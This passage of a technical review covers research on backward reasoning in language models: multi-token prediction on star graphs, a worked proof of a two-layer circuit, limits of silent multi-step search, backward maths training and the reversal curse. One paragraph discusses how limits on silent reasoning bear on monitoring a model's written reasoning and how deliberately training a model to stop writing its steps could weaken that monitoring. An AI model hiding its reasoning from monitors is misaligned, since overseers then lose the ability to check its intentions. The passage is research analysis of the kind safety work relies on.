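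The evidence is also less independent than it might appear from the number of papers. Kwangjun Ahn, Alex Lamb and John Langford co-wrote the papers on all three of the newer designs, and in each paper the newest method comes out ahead. This is no reason to doubt the results, but a method's failure as a baseline in a paper proposing another method is weaker evidence than its success in the paper that introduced it.

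### Look-ahead when the graph is in the weights

In all the star-graph studies, the prompt contains the links. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead studies a model that has to learn one fixed graph of 100 nodes from example paths. Each training text gives the start, the target and then a path between them, while each test gives only the start and target. In the hard tests, the model has never seen the target on any path through the start node or its neighbours, so it has to combine what it learned from several paths.

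The analysis uses a simplified one-layer model in which a "transfer matrix" converts the forecast for the next node into a forecast for the node after that. Training makes this matrix resemble the graph's table of links. If the training paths to target *t* pass through node *b*, the error in the two-step forecast raises the score of every node that links to *b* as a possible step towards *t*, including nodes that never appeared on a path to *t*. During training, information about reaching the target therefore spreads backwards along the links, one step at a time. At test time, the model picks a neighbour of the current node with a high score for the target, which requires no chain of look-ups. The analysis therefore explains why the model is more accurate and stores more knowledge, but it does not show that the model traces a chain backwards when prompted.

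As a side effect, the same update strengthens some links that don't exist, though Zhong and colleagues found that this noise was small.

On tests that needed two steps beyond the observed paths, next-token prediction scored 63.8 per cent, the parallel design 66.4 and DeepSeek's sequential design 67.8. Zhong and colleagues' version, which also feeds the true next token into the transfer step and uses a six-layer transformer there, scored 72.6 with a look-ahead of two and 72.8 with three. The parallel design fell to 62.2 with a look-ahead of three, slightly below next-token prediction.

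They also tested Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, as path-finding in a fixed graph. With the largest training set, next-token prediction solved 77.9 per cent of the puzzles, parallel outputs 76.3, the sequential design 80.2 and the best new version 85.7. The sequential design beat the parallel one here, the reverse of what Ahn and colleagues found on star graphs. This may be because giving the extra layer the true next token helps a model learn which links exist, as Blocksworld requires, but lets it avoid planning when the links are already in the prompt, as they are for star graphs.

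### Effects on ordinary language models

On ordinary text, the gains from these objectives are much smaller. The next-latent experiments used models with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text and tested on multiple-choice benchmarks. Next-token prediction averaged 58.8 per cent, parallel outputs 58.7, joint prediction between 58.6 and 58.8, and the best next-latent model 59.2. The added objectives also made the models slightly worse at predicting the next word. Multiple-choice questions demand little planning, so they may miss a benefit that would show up on other tasks. Huang and colleagues cite earlier gains on maths and code.

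Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for a change inside the models instead. They compressed groups of internal vectors into a small set of codes and measured how much information the codes for the prompt carry about the codes for the text that follows. On tasks that require looking further ahead, such as path-finding, the prompt's vectors contained information about tokens well beyond the next one, while on tasks where only local grammar mattered, the information was mostly about the next token. Multi-token training made the models only modestly less short-sighted, and the task made more difference than the training objective. The measure is a statistical association averaged over many prompts, so it can detect that a model prepares for later tokens but not whether it works back from them.

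## A proof that predicting two tokens ahead yields backward tracing

Huang and colleagues work out mathematically how the extra targets in multi-token prediction change a model's weights, which accuracy gains alone don't show. They study the smallest star graph, which has two arms of two links. In their account, the second output trains the lower layer of a two-layer model to fetch the end node, and the upper layer can then learn to look up the node before it. With arms this short, the whole task is one look-up back from the end. Yang and colleagues' proof covers longer paths, but their model writes down its steps, so each forward pass still does only one look-up.

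### A two-layer model with three targets

In the paper's example, the links are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, the end node is 0 and the start node is 3. The links form the arms 3→7→2 and 3→6→0, so the answer is 3, 6, 0. The model reads the links, then the end node, then the start node, for a total of ten tokens.

```
3 7   6 0   7 2   3 6   0 3
```

The final 3 is also the first node of the path, so the first token the model has to produce is the middle node, 6.

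An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to the vector at that position, which mixes information from different layers in the same numbers. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) appends the output instead, so that trained networks can be converted into readable Python code. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) formally defines this design as the disentangled transformer and proves that it is equivalent to an ordinary attention-only transformer. The disentangled transformer's vectors grow with every layer, but it is always clear which numbers came from which layer.

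Huang and colleagues use two such layers with one attention head each, then remove most of the weights. Four tables of ten by ten remain. C₁ and C₂ score pairs of nodes, and P₁ and P₂ score pairs of positions. If Z is the table whose row *t* has a 1 in the column of the node at position *t* and zeros elsewhere, the attention weights of the two layers are

S₁ = softmax(mask(Z C₁ Zᵀ + P₁))

S₂ = softmax(mask(S₁ (Z C₂ Zᵀ + P₂)))

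and the two outputs are

next token: last row of S₂ S₁ Z

token after next: last row of S₁ Z

Layer 1 copies a token to each position. At each position, layer 2 searches the original tokens for the one layer 1 copied there and returns whatever layer 1 copied to the matching position. The next-token output comes from layer 2, and the two-ahead output comes directly from layer 1. Attention weights sum to one, so both outputs are already probabilities.

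Each graph supplies three targets. Half of the loss comes from the two-ahead output, which should give the end node, 0. A quarter comes from the next-token output, which should give 6. For the remaining quarter, 6 replaces the 3 at the end of the prompt, and the next-token output should give 0.

Huang and colleagues chose these restrictions to match the weights they saw in trained two-layer models. The reduced model still fails with next-token prediction and succeeds with a look-ahead of two.

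### Finding the 6 by hand

In the solution, layer 1 copies to each position the token just before it. Position 1 has nothing before it and keeps its own.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Copied by layer 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

At position 10, this rule fetches the end node, 0. At position 4, which holds the second half of the link 6→0, the same rule fetches the first half, 6. Layer 2 at position 10 then searches the original tokens for 0, finds it at position 4, and returns the 6 that layer 1 copied there. If the end node had been 2, layer 1 would have fetched 2, layer 2 would have found it at position 6, and the answer would have been 7.

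The 0 also occurs at position 9, in the question, so layer 2 needs a penalty that keeps it from attending there. In this example, attending to position 9 would also have returned 6, but only because the last link in the list happens to end in 6.

Corollary 1 of the paper gives weights that do all this. For some large number γ, P₁ has γ wherever one position directly follows the other, C₂ has γ on its diagonal so that each node matches itself, and P₂ has −γ in row 9, column 9. Everything else is zero, which leaves 20 non-zero weights out of 400. At position 10, the weight that layer 1 puts on position 9 is

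e^γ / (e^γ + 9)

which is 0.1 for γ = 0, 0.94 for γ = 5 and 0.9996 for γ = 10. With γ = 10, the model as a whole gives 6 a probability above 0.999.

The two-layer model of Nichani and colleagues learns an induction head. When each token depends on the one before it, the model's first layer copies the previous token, as the first layer does here. Its second layer then searches the copied tokens for the current node and returns the original token at the match, which moves forwards along a link. The circuit here searches the original tokens and returns the copied one, so it moves backwards, like one step of the deduction heads that Brinkmann and colleagues found in their tree model.

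### How training finds the circuit

Theorem 1 states that the finished circuit is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, provided that three attention weights equal 1. In the example, layer 1 must attend from position 10 to position 9 and from position 4 to position 3, and layer 2 must attend from position 10 to position 4. The gradient is zero because of the derivative of softmax, diag(*s*) − *s sᵀ*, where *s* is a row of attention weights. This derivative is zero when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so small changes to the scores have no effect.

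Training might not reach every stationary point, so Theorem 2 describes how the weights change from the start of training. It assumes gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and divides training into two phases.

In the first phase, only the two-ahead loss operates, and only on layer 1. Huang and colleagues hold C₁ at zero and let each score in P₁ depend only on the distance between the two positions. Let *s*ₚ be the weight that position 10 puts on the previous position and *s*꜀ the weight it puts on each of the eight positions in the list. The end node occurs once in the question and once in the list, so the two-ahead output gives it a probability of *s*ₚ + *s*꜀. The scores then change at these rates:

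previous position: *s*ₚ / (*s*ₚ + *s*꜀) − *s*ₚ

each list position: ⅛ · *s*꜀ / (*s*ₚ + *s*꜀) − *s*꜀

All ten weights start at 0.1. The score for the previous position therefore begins to rise at a rate of 0.4, while the score for each list position falls at a rate of 0.0375. The end node is always at position 9, whereas its place in the list changes from graph to graph, so looking one position back is the only rule that always pays. The proof shows that the gap keeps growing, until layer 1 looks only at the previous position. (The factor ⅛ treats the end node as equally likely to be anywhere in the list. It can only be the second node of a link, but the argument still goes through with that corrected.)

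In the second phase, Huang and colleagues freeze layer 1 and train layer 2 on the next-token loss for the 6. Every position now holds the token before it, so layer 2 only has to learn which position to read. The diagonal of C₂ and the penalty on position 9 grow without limit, while the other entries of C₂ settle at finite negative values. Layer 2 ends up attending to the end node's place in the list.

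The first phase works because the two-ahead loss doesn't depend on C₂ or P₂, so layer 1 receives a training signal that hasn't passed through the untrained layer above it. The paper calls this gradient decoupling. In an earlier theory for a graph stored in the weights, Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention on the target node by hand, so they assumed the step that the paper derives for this phase. Their theorems also give only the direction of each update, not where training ends.

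### Why next-token training goes elsewhere

With next-token prediction, layer 1 receives a gradient only through layer 2. Theorem 3 considers the moment when all of layer 2's weights are still zero. Layer 2 then attends equally to all ten positions, so the model's output is an average of everything layer 1 has copied. The target, 6, occurs somewhere in the list but never at position 9, which holds the 0. If layer 1 looks one back from position 10, it copies that 0, which lowers the average probability of the right answer.

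In the proof, the first update of next-token training changes the score for the previous position in proportion to 1/648 − 1/100, which is negative, and the score for every greater distance in proportion to 1/648 + 1/400, which is positive. This moves layer 1 away from the rule that the circuit needs.

This calculation covers only the first update, and it leaves out a target. Next-token training also includes the step after the 6, where the right answer is the 0 at position 9. By the same calculation, that target's initial pull towards the previous position is several times as strong as the push away from it. The reduced model did fail with next-token prediction in the experiments, but Theorem 3 doesn't establish why.

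The result also depends on starting layer 2 at exactly zero. Nichani and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training can teach a first layer to copy the previous token, for sequences in which each token depends on the one before. They start the second layer with a weak tendency to match identical tokens, and the signal that reaches the first layer is proportional to the strength of that tendency. Their proof also trains one layer at a time, but freezing a layer still makes the training schedule in Theorem 2 different from the usual one, in which all the losses change all the layers together.

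### The step after the 6

The circuit itself also gets this target wrong. Once the model has written 6, it should write 0. Layer 1 uses only positions, so it again copies the 0 from position 9, and layer 2 again looks up the node before 0, which is 6. The circuit therefore writes 3, 6, 6, with a second 6 instead of 0.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge this mistake in their appendix, but argue that training would not correct it because the gradient there is tiny, on the order of e^(−γ). Their estimate omits the division by the probability of the right answer that appears in their gradient formula. In the example this probability is about 3e^(−γ), so the exponential factors cancel and the gradient does not shrink as γ grows. Theorem 1 and the claim in Corollary 1 that the loss approaches zero therefore hold for the two targets at position 10 but not for the full training loss.

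This limitation is minor because the 0 is the easy part of the answer. A network with more heads would have room to copy it from the question. Still, the proof explains only how a model could learn to choose the leading node, not how it could solve the whole task.

### What the layout and the wiring contribute

In layer 1, looking one token back works for both the links and the question, because the two nodes of a link are adjacent and the prompt puts the end node directly before the start node. If the question gave the start node first, position 10 would hold the end node, and looking one token back would fetch the 3. To fetch the end node, layer 1 would then need a different rule at position 10 than at position 4.

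The assumption about distances matters just as much. The two-ahead loss directly changes the scores only at position 10. Position 4 also learns to look back because Theorem 2 assumes that scores depend only on distance, so whatever position 10 learns applies at every position. Some relative position encodings have this property, but the assumption means that the model learns to prepare the links without the loss directly training it to do so.

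The evidence for such a shared rule in the trained two-layer model is a set of heat maps for this one prompt. Huang and colleagues describe layer 1 as looking back sharply from positions 10 and 4 and diffusely elsewhere. But a model that can also answer a question about 2 has to look back from position 6 as well. The causal mask prevents positions 4 and 6 from attending to the question, so layer 1 cannot treat them differently depending on which end node comes later.

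The decoupling depends on how the outputs connect to the layers. In the reduced model, the two-ahead output reads only layer 1 and the next-token output reads only layer 2. In a standard transformer with parallel outputs, every output reads the final vector, which is the sum of what all the layers added, so the next-token loss also has a direct route to layer 1, and the two-ahead loss also passes through every later layer. Some decoupling may remain, since an output can learn to rely on what an early layer added, but the proof doesn't cover this.

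With three nodes on the path, the token two ahead is the end node. The extra output only has to copy a token that is always in the same place, which a single layer can do. In the five-node arms of the accuracy experiments, with a look-ahead of two, the extra target at the leading node is instead the third node of the path, and finding it takes two look-ups back from the end. No layer can learn that in isolation at the start of training, the way layer 1 learns its step in Theorem 2.

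### The eight-layer check

Huang and colleagues trained an eight-layer, eight-head model on five-node arms with a look-ahead of three, and they offer its attention maps as evidence that the mechanism carries over to a standard transformer.

The set-up differs from the theory in several ways. In one example, the path is 49, 63, 31, 73, 18. When the model chooses 63, its three outputs have the targets 63, 31 and 73, so none of them has to predict the end node, 18. The extra output that trained layer 1 in the proof has no direct counterpart at this step. One position later, after 63, the third output has 18 as its target and can copy it from the question. That might teach some layer to fetch the end node, but next-token prediction failed even though it also has 18 as a target, at the last step.

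The layout also differs. The question gives the start node before the end node, and the start node appears again after an equals sign. The distance from the point of decision back to the end node therefore no longer equals the distance between the two nodes of a link, so one fixed step back can't cover both distances.

The paper says the attention maps perfectly corroborate the theory. The model's focus on the end node fits the theory, but the maps contain no evidence about gradients. They also don't show the look-ups from 18 to 73, 31 and 63 that would have to follow. Layers 5 to 8 are enough for those three steps, but the maps can't rule out a forward search.

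### An isolated signal or easier problems

Frydenlund's explanation, that future targets help by adding easier cases, doesn't depend on which layer the gradient reaches. In the path above, 73 is one look-up back from the end, 31 is two and 63 is three. When the model chooses 63, it has seen only the start of the arm, so predicting any of the three requires working back from 18. A node can also be a target again at later positions, each time one link closer to the last node revealed.

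For arms with three nodes, the two explanations describe much the same process. Fetching the end node takes no look-ups and finding the node before it takes one, and in Theorem 2 the model learns these two problems in that order. The theorem also explains why the easier problem has to come first, which Frydenlund leaves open. Layer 2 has nothing useful to search for until layer 1 delivers the end node.

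The two versions differ on longer arms, where Frydenlund's has better support. It covers the look-ahead of two on five-node arms, which the theorem doesn't. It also accounts for models that learned the task by plain next-token prediction when the question sometimes named a random node of the arm. Those models had no extra output, so they lacked the isolated signal to layer 1 that the proof describes.

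The two-layer model suggests how such questions could still help. If a question sometimes named 6 as the node to reach, then 6 would be both the token at position 9 and the next token. The next-token loss would then favour looking one position back. An easier problem might therefore supply the same signal that the second output supplies in the proof.

An experiment on five-node arms could separate the two ideas. Researchers could add an output trained only to predict the end node at the point where the model chooses the leading node. This would train the lower layers to fetch the end node without training them on the intermediate problems. If the model still failed, the isolated signal would not be enough, and the benefit of look-ahead on longer arms would have to come from the nodes in between.

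## How many backward steps a model can take, silently and in writing

Huang and colleagues' proof covers a single backward look-up from the end. How many more a model can make depends on whether it must answer in one forward pass or can write out its steps first. Xu and colleagues tested both cases on star graphs, with models ranging from a small transformer to GPT-5.4.

### Arms of one length at a time

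The graphs have two, three, four, five or ten arms. Xu and colleagues count each link as one step, so a three-link arm takes three steps, although its leading node is only two look-ups back from the end. Each training run uses one number of arms and one arm length, and the model has to give only the leading node. Every model started on three-link arms. If it beat guessing for at least one number of arms, the researchers reset it to its original weights, so that it had no practice on shorter arms, and trained it on arms one link longer. They stopped at the length where it failed for every number of arms.

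The table gives the longest arms each model learned. The Qwen models come from Alibaba, and the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Training graphs per run | Longest arms learned | Numbers of arms solved at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million weights) | 100,000 | 3 links | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 links | all |
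| Qwen 2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 links | all |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 links | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 links | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 links | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

GPT-4o could handle arms only two links longer than a transformer with 1.6 million weights could. Model size helped more with the number of arms. The small transformer failed on ten arms even when each had only three links, while every larger model solved those graphs. The length of the arms matters more than the total size of the graph. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten arms of three links (31 nodes) but failed on graphs with two arms of six links (13 nodes).

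Five links is a generous estimate of what the two best models can trace. At that length, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four and five arms but at chance with two, three and ten. GPT-4o solved the task with every number of arms except four. Nothing about the task makes four arms harder than ten, so these gaps seem to come from random variation between training runs, which Frydenlund also saw. Repeating the runs might remove some of the gaps. At six links, though, both models failed with every number of arms.

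The large models also had little training data, because of the cost. Xu and colleagues concede that more data might raise the limit but think it unlikely, because one extra link takes a model from near-perfect scores to guessing. In Frydenlund's work, training on 100 million graphs didn't help a small transformer handle four-link arms, which supports their view for small networks. More data could still help a large pretrained model.

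The models learned in two stages. First they learned to answer with some neighbour of the start node, which brought accuracy up to chance. In the second stage, accuracy either jumped to nearly 100 per cent or stayed at chance, and where it stayed at chance, the small transformer went on to memorise its training graphs. With ten arms, the small transformer never completed the first stage. With longer arms, models completed the first stage but not the second.

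*Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models, identifies the number of layers as the main limit on silent reasoning. That doesn't seem to be what limited the small transformer, which still scored at chance on four-link arms when Xu and colleagues increased its layers from eight to 16 and then 32. More attention heads and longer vectors didn't help either, and eight heads made the three-link results worse. Eight layers are plenty in theory, since a construction in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* lets a network of *k* layers look 1 + 2^(*k*−3) steps ahead, or 33 steps for eight layers, although it needs attention without a causal mask.

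### Finding a method and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues tested models on longer arms than the models had trained on, to separate what a network can carry out from what it discovers in training. They took each model at the hardest setting it had solved and tested it without further training on arms of three to ten links.

Qwen3-32B, trained only on five-link arms, still beat guessing on arms of eight links. The same model trained directly on six-link arms never got above chance. Its layers can therefore carry out a search that it doesn't learn from training on the final answer alone. Xu and colleagues give eight steps as the limit for the best models, though they also report that GPT-4o stayed above chance four links beyond its training length of five, which would make nine. Either figure is the limit for doing detectably better than guessing. Scores declined steadily beyond the training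 length, and Qwen 2.5-7B couldn't manage even one extra link.

The limit on discovery applies when all training problems are the same length. Saparov and colleagues trained on problems of varying length, and ordinary text presumably varies too. Even Qwen3-8B, the weakest pretrained model in the tests without fine-tuning, beat guessing on three-link arms, so fine-tuning partly strengthened an ability that had begun to develop in pretraining.

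### Which way the models search

To find out whether the small transformer traces backwards, Xu and colleagues define a backtracking ratio. They take the attention from the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, and add it up over all the layers:

backtracking ratio = attention on the links of the correct arm ÷ attention on all the links

A model that spreads its attention evenly over *k* arms has a ratio of 1/*k*. On the four-link graphs, which the small transformer failed to learn, the ratios were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for two, three, four, five and ten arms, almost exactly 1/*k*. On the three-link graphs, which it learned, the ratio was well above 1/*k* with three or more arms.

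With two arms, the ratio was 0.50 even though the model had solved the task. A forward solver that follows one arm and judges the other by elimination would follow the correct arm half the time, so its ratio would average 0.50. Following both arms at once would give the same ratio.

A ratio near 1/*k* is therefore ambiguous, because a model that searches all the arms in parallel gets the same score as one that has learned nothing. A high ratio is more informative, but it adds up the layers and so loses the order of the look-ups. The attention maps show some of that order. With four and five arms, the early layers attend to the end node and the later layers attend to links progressively closer to the start. This is good evidence of backward tracing, but weaker than Brinkmann and colleagues' swaps between trees, because attention weights don't show that the model uses what it attends to.

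For the large models, the evidence comes from their mistakes on arms longer than those in training. A model trained on three-link arms might learn to go two look-ups back from the end. Given the arm 4→8→2→7→6 with end node 6, it would find 7, then 2, and stop there, answering 2 instead of 8. A model that searched forwards and made a mistake would be more likely to name the first node of another arm. Of Qwen 2.5-7B's errors, 95 per cent were nodes further along the correct arm, and models that had only learned to guess never made this mistake. The share was smaller in more capable models. Xu and colleagues suggest that those models learn several methods at once, but they didn't test this.

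### GPT-5.4 and other recent models

OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so Xu and colleagues could test it only by prompting, with its hidden reasoning switched off. Without examples, it beat guessing on arms of up to five links. It narrowly missed at six links, where it got 25 of 100 questions right with ten arms, one short of the 26 it needed. Adding three solved examples to the prompt, each with only the graph, the question and the answer, raised its average skill score from 0.46 to 0.82 at five links and from 0.19 to 0.63 at six. With these examples, it beat guessing at seven links but not at eight.

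Seven links is probably a minimum for GPT-5.4, because fine-tuning took the other models as far as examples in the prompt did, or one link further. Xu and colleagues conclude that scale alone does little for silent search, but their figures could also be read as showing a larger effect. With the same three examples, GPT-4o reached four links, three fewer than GPT-5.4. That gap is larger than the gain from the small transformer to GPT-4o when both were fine-tuned. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and later models may go further.

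Other recent models have been tested on different puzzles, with look-ups that run forwards. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models chained questions, such as who won a Nobel Prize in the year found by adding an element's atomic number to 1900. When the prompt included a table for every look-up and repeated the whole problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 made two or three look-ups in a row without error and got more than 75 per cent of four-step questions right. When the models had to recall the facts instead, Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-step and 34 per cent of three-step questions correctly, against 9.7 and 3.9 per cent for the much older GPT-4. No model did much better than chance on four-step questions without tables.

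Padding by counting from 1 to 300 before the answer also raised Gemini 3 Pro's three-step score from 18 to 34 per cent, although the numbers contain nothing useful. Each extra token gives the layers another position at which to compute. The star-graph prompts gave the graph once and asked for an immediate answer. The limit might be higher if the prompt repeated the graph after the question, because the causal mask would no longer hide the end node from the links in the second copy.

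### Writing the path backwards

For the written version of the task, Xu and colleagues trained models to output the path from the end node back to the leading node. In the ten-node example, the target became 7, 2, 8 instead of 8. All four Qwen models learned this within about 20 weight updates or, judging by the batch sizes, about 640 graphs for the smaller two and 160 for the larger two. They then solved nearly all graphs with arms of 20 links, the longest tested. The small transformer was less reliable. It mastered most shapes but failed completely on a few with five or ten arms, and its average skill at 20 links was 0.78.

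As with Frydenlund's reversed scratchpad, each forward pass here needs only one look-up. But the training answers also spelled out every step, and the prompt for the large models described the method. The jump from five links to 20 therefore measures what a model can do once it has been taught to trace backwards in writing. When Frydenlund's networks could list the nodes of an arm in any order, they never converged on the backward one.

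A model can learn to do some of the written steps silently. Xu and colleagues first trained the small transformer on the full target 7, 2, 8, then on 2, 8, and finally on 8 alone, so that it had to do more of the search silently at each stage. On graphs with two arms, this raised the distance it could trace silently from three links to six, with a perfect score. At seven links it was wrong every time. With three or more arms it still got no further than three links, so the gain was limited to two-arm graphs, where a solver can work by elimination.

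Xu and colleagues see a safety benefit in these limits. Some developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of harmful intentions, which works only if the model has to write down the reasoning that matters. A model that can't discover how to do long searches silently would have to write them down. The argument is strongest for methods that a model must find by itself from final answers, and weaker where training includes easier versions of a problem or where someone deliberately trains the model to stop writing its steps.

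### A one-layer model that writes the path and reverses it

Yang and colleagues prove that one layer is enough for paths of any length if the model writes out its steps. In their set-up, each link enters the model as a single position that holds two vectors, one for the parent node and one for the child. This input format already brings the two nodes together, which the six-layer model studied by Brinkmann and colleagues used its first layer to do.

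For the path from goal to root, the model needs one attention head and one trainable matrix, B. The last position holds the current node. The head compares that node with the child in every link, copies the link that matches, and writes it down. The parent in the copied link becomes the new current node. With the links 4→8, 8→2 and 2→7 and the goal 7, the model writes 2→7, then 8→2, then 4→8. Ideally, B gives a score of α to a node matched with itself and zero to any other pair. On the ten-node example, there are nine links and two positions for the question, so the first look-up puts a weight of

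e^α / (e^α + 10)

on the right link. That is 0.94 for α = 5 and 0.9995 for α = 10.

The proof also covers training by gradient descent on complete binary trees, starting with B at zero and with the correct earlier steps supplied. The self-matching scores keep growing while the others stay small, and the number of updates needed to reduce the loss to ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε. Because the model learns a matching rule rather than specific trees, with enough training its error on trees of other shapes also goes to zero, if their labels come from the same set.

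Producing the path from root to goal takes a second head and a mark on every position, either "back" or "forward". The original links are all marked "forward". The first head still finds the pair whose second node is the current node, but it now swaps the two nodes as it copies them. The second head sets the mark.

| Step | Current node | What the first head copies | Pair written | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
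| 1 | 7 | link 2→7 | 7, 2 | back |
| 2 | 2 | link 8→2 | 2, 8 | back |
| 3 | 8 | link 4→8 | 8, 4 | back |
| 4 | 4 | its own pair 8, 4 | 4, 8 | forward |
| 5 | 8 | its own pair 2, 8 | 8, 2 | forward |
| 6 | 2 | its own pair 7, 2 | 2, 7 | forward |

At step 5, several pairs have 8 in second place, including the original link 4→8 and the pair 2, 8, which the model wrote itself. The marks determine which one the model uses. While the current mark is "back", the first head gives more weight to pairs marked "forward", which are the original links. Once the current mark changes to "forward", the head gives more weight to pairs marked "back", which the model wrote. The change happens when the current node is the root, 4, because the second head then matches a position in the question that holds only the root and a "forward" mark, and copies that mark.

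Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds this arrangement too, though more slowly, with the number of updates growing as ε to the power −1.5. In small experiments, the loss fell to near zero on 1,024 random trees with up to three children per node. As in the star-graph experiment, the training answers contained the whole backward path. The theorems explain how a model learns to write out the backward path from such examples, but they don't show whether it would work backwards without them.

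### Backward reasoning on mathematics problems

Mathematics problems don't give the model a list of links, and what counts as backward is less clear. In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched three standard test sets, GSM8K (school word problems), MATH-500 (harder problems) and AIME (an American competition). They found 171 problems that they judged quicker to solve backwards. They favour problems with a clear goal and reversible steps. But their worked example is a proof by contradiction, which assumes the opposite of the goal and then reasons forwards from it, a much looser idea than tracing a chain.

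The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generated the training data by turning existing problems into three kinds of backward question. In an invented example, a baker fills 6 boxes with 4 cakes each, sells 20 cakes and has 4 left. The first kind of question gives the 4 left over and asks for the number of boxes. The second gives an intermediate result, such as the 24 cakes, and asks what conditions lead to it. The third asks the model to find a mistake in the working, which tests checking more than working backwards. DeepSeek-R1 also wrote the backward solutions, then judged whether its own answers were right.

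Fine-tuning went from easy problems to hard ones, with some forward solutions mixed in so that the models would keep their ability to reason forwards. Reinforcement learning then rewarded correct answers, especially short ones, and rewarded the model for opening with the label, forward or backward, that a small classifier chose for the problem. The next table compares the percentage of correct answers for each model and its own starting point. The first average covers the three standard sets and 300 generated backward questions, and the second covers only the 171 backward problems.

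| Starting model | All four sets, before | After | Backward problems, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 64.6 | 71.0 | 54.7 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.9 | 74.7 | 63.3 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7 | 84.7 | 77.3 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4 | 87.9 | 80.7 | 85.1 |

The gains on backward problems are larger, but a few questions inflate them. The average weights the three sets equally, although AIME seems to contribute only 12 of the 171 problems, since its scores are all multiples of one twelfth. For Qwen3-8B, two more correct AIME answers account for 5.6 of the 7.4 points gained.

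It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from reasoning backwards. Fine-tuning on the backward data left Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B slightly worse on average than before, at 82.0 and 86.0 per cent. The improvement came with reinforcement learning, which rewards any correct answer and might have helped without the backward data. A model trained the same way on forward solutions alone would settle this, but Liu and colleagues compare only the stages of their own method. They do show that the trained Qwen3-14B adapts its approach to the problem, reasoning backwards on 12 per cent of GSM8K problems and 79 per cent of the generated backward questions. Its answers were also about 31 per cent shorter than before.

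Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Imbuing Large Language Models with Bidirectional Logic for Robust Chain Repair*, use a later step of a solution as a target. One model drafts a full solution, and a program such as the proof checker Lean finds the first faulty step. A second model receives the correct steps before the fault and the next step the program can confirm, and writes the missing steps between them. The confirmed later step comes before the gap in the input, so the causal mask doesn't hide it. For training data, the researchers cut three to seven consecutive steps out of correct solutions.

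On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, this method scored 53.7 per cent, against 47.3 for the best baseline, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that took a vote over several solutions. The method did best when the target was the nearest confirmed step, and scored 2.9 points lower when the target was two confirmed steps further on. However, the baselines had no program to locate their mistakes, and no version of the method ran without a target, so the gain could come as much from locating the error as from having a target.

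Working back from the goal has a clearer purpose when a problem can't be solved. In *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a problem that asks how many apples John had originally if he bought some and gave 3 to Mary. Their prompt tells the model to start from the quantity wanted, list what it would need to find it, and check each item against the text. This shows that the problem doesn't give the number of apples left, much as working back from a goal led MYCIN to the facts it had to ask for.

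The method involves no training, and the baseline is the same model without it. On a set based on MATH problems, GPT-5's accuracy in judging whether information was missing rose from 81 to 90 per cent, or nine more correct answers out of about 100. On a set based on GSM8K, where it already scored 93 per cent, it gained three points. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model, improved far more on the GSM8K set, from 45 to 72 per cent. On the MATH set, however, it more often reported missing information in complete problems, and its accuracy on those fell from 81 to 76 per cent.

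## Facts learned in one direction and asked in the other

In nearly all the experiments so far, the prompt listed the links. When a model has to recall them from its weights instead, it can fail to trace even a single step back because of the reversal curse.

Reversing a fact takes more than reordering its words. "Ada is the mother of Ben" becomes "Ben is a child of Ada", and "Ada is an architect" has no reverse that identifies one person. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that the usual shorthand for the problem, "A is B" and "B is A", can mislead for this reason.

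### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. They had GPT-4 invent names and matching descriptions, such as the director of a certain film, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on short sentences that paired them. They divided the facts into three groups of 30. One group always put the name first, one always put the description first, and one gave both orders in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed. With 30 paraphrases of each sentence, the training set had 3,600 documents.

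They then asked about the first two groups in new wordings. The table gives the percentage of exact answers from the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion weights.

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50 per cent is low partly because a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.

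A model could score zero and still have partly learned the fact, if training made the right name more probable but not the most probable. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the log-probability of the right name with that of a random name from the training set. They found no significant difference over 12 runs with models of four sizes. In 11 of the 12 runs, the right name was slightly less probable than the random one.

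Neither a larger data set of 40,000 documents nor a different fine-tuning method helped. The same failure occurred with instructions. Llama-1 models answered more than 80 per cent of held-out questions when trained on instructions that gave the question before the answer, but less than 7 per cent when the instructions gave the answer first.

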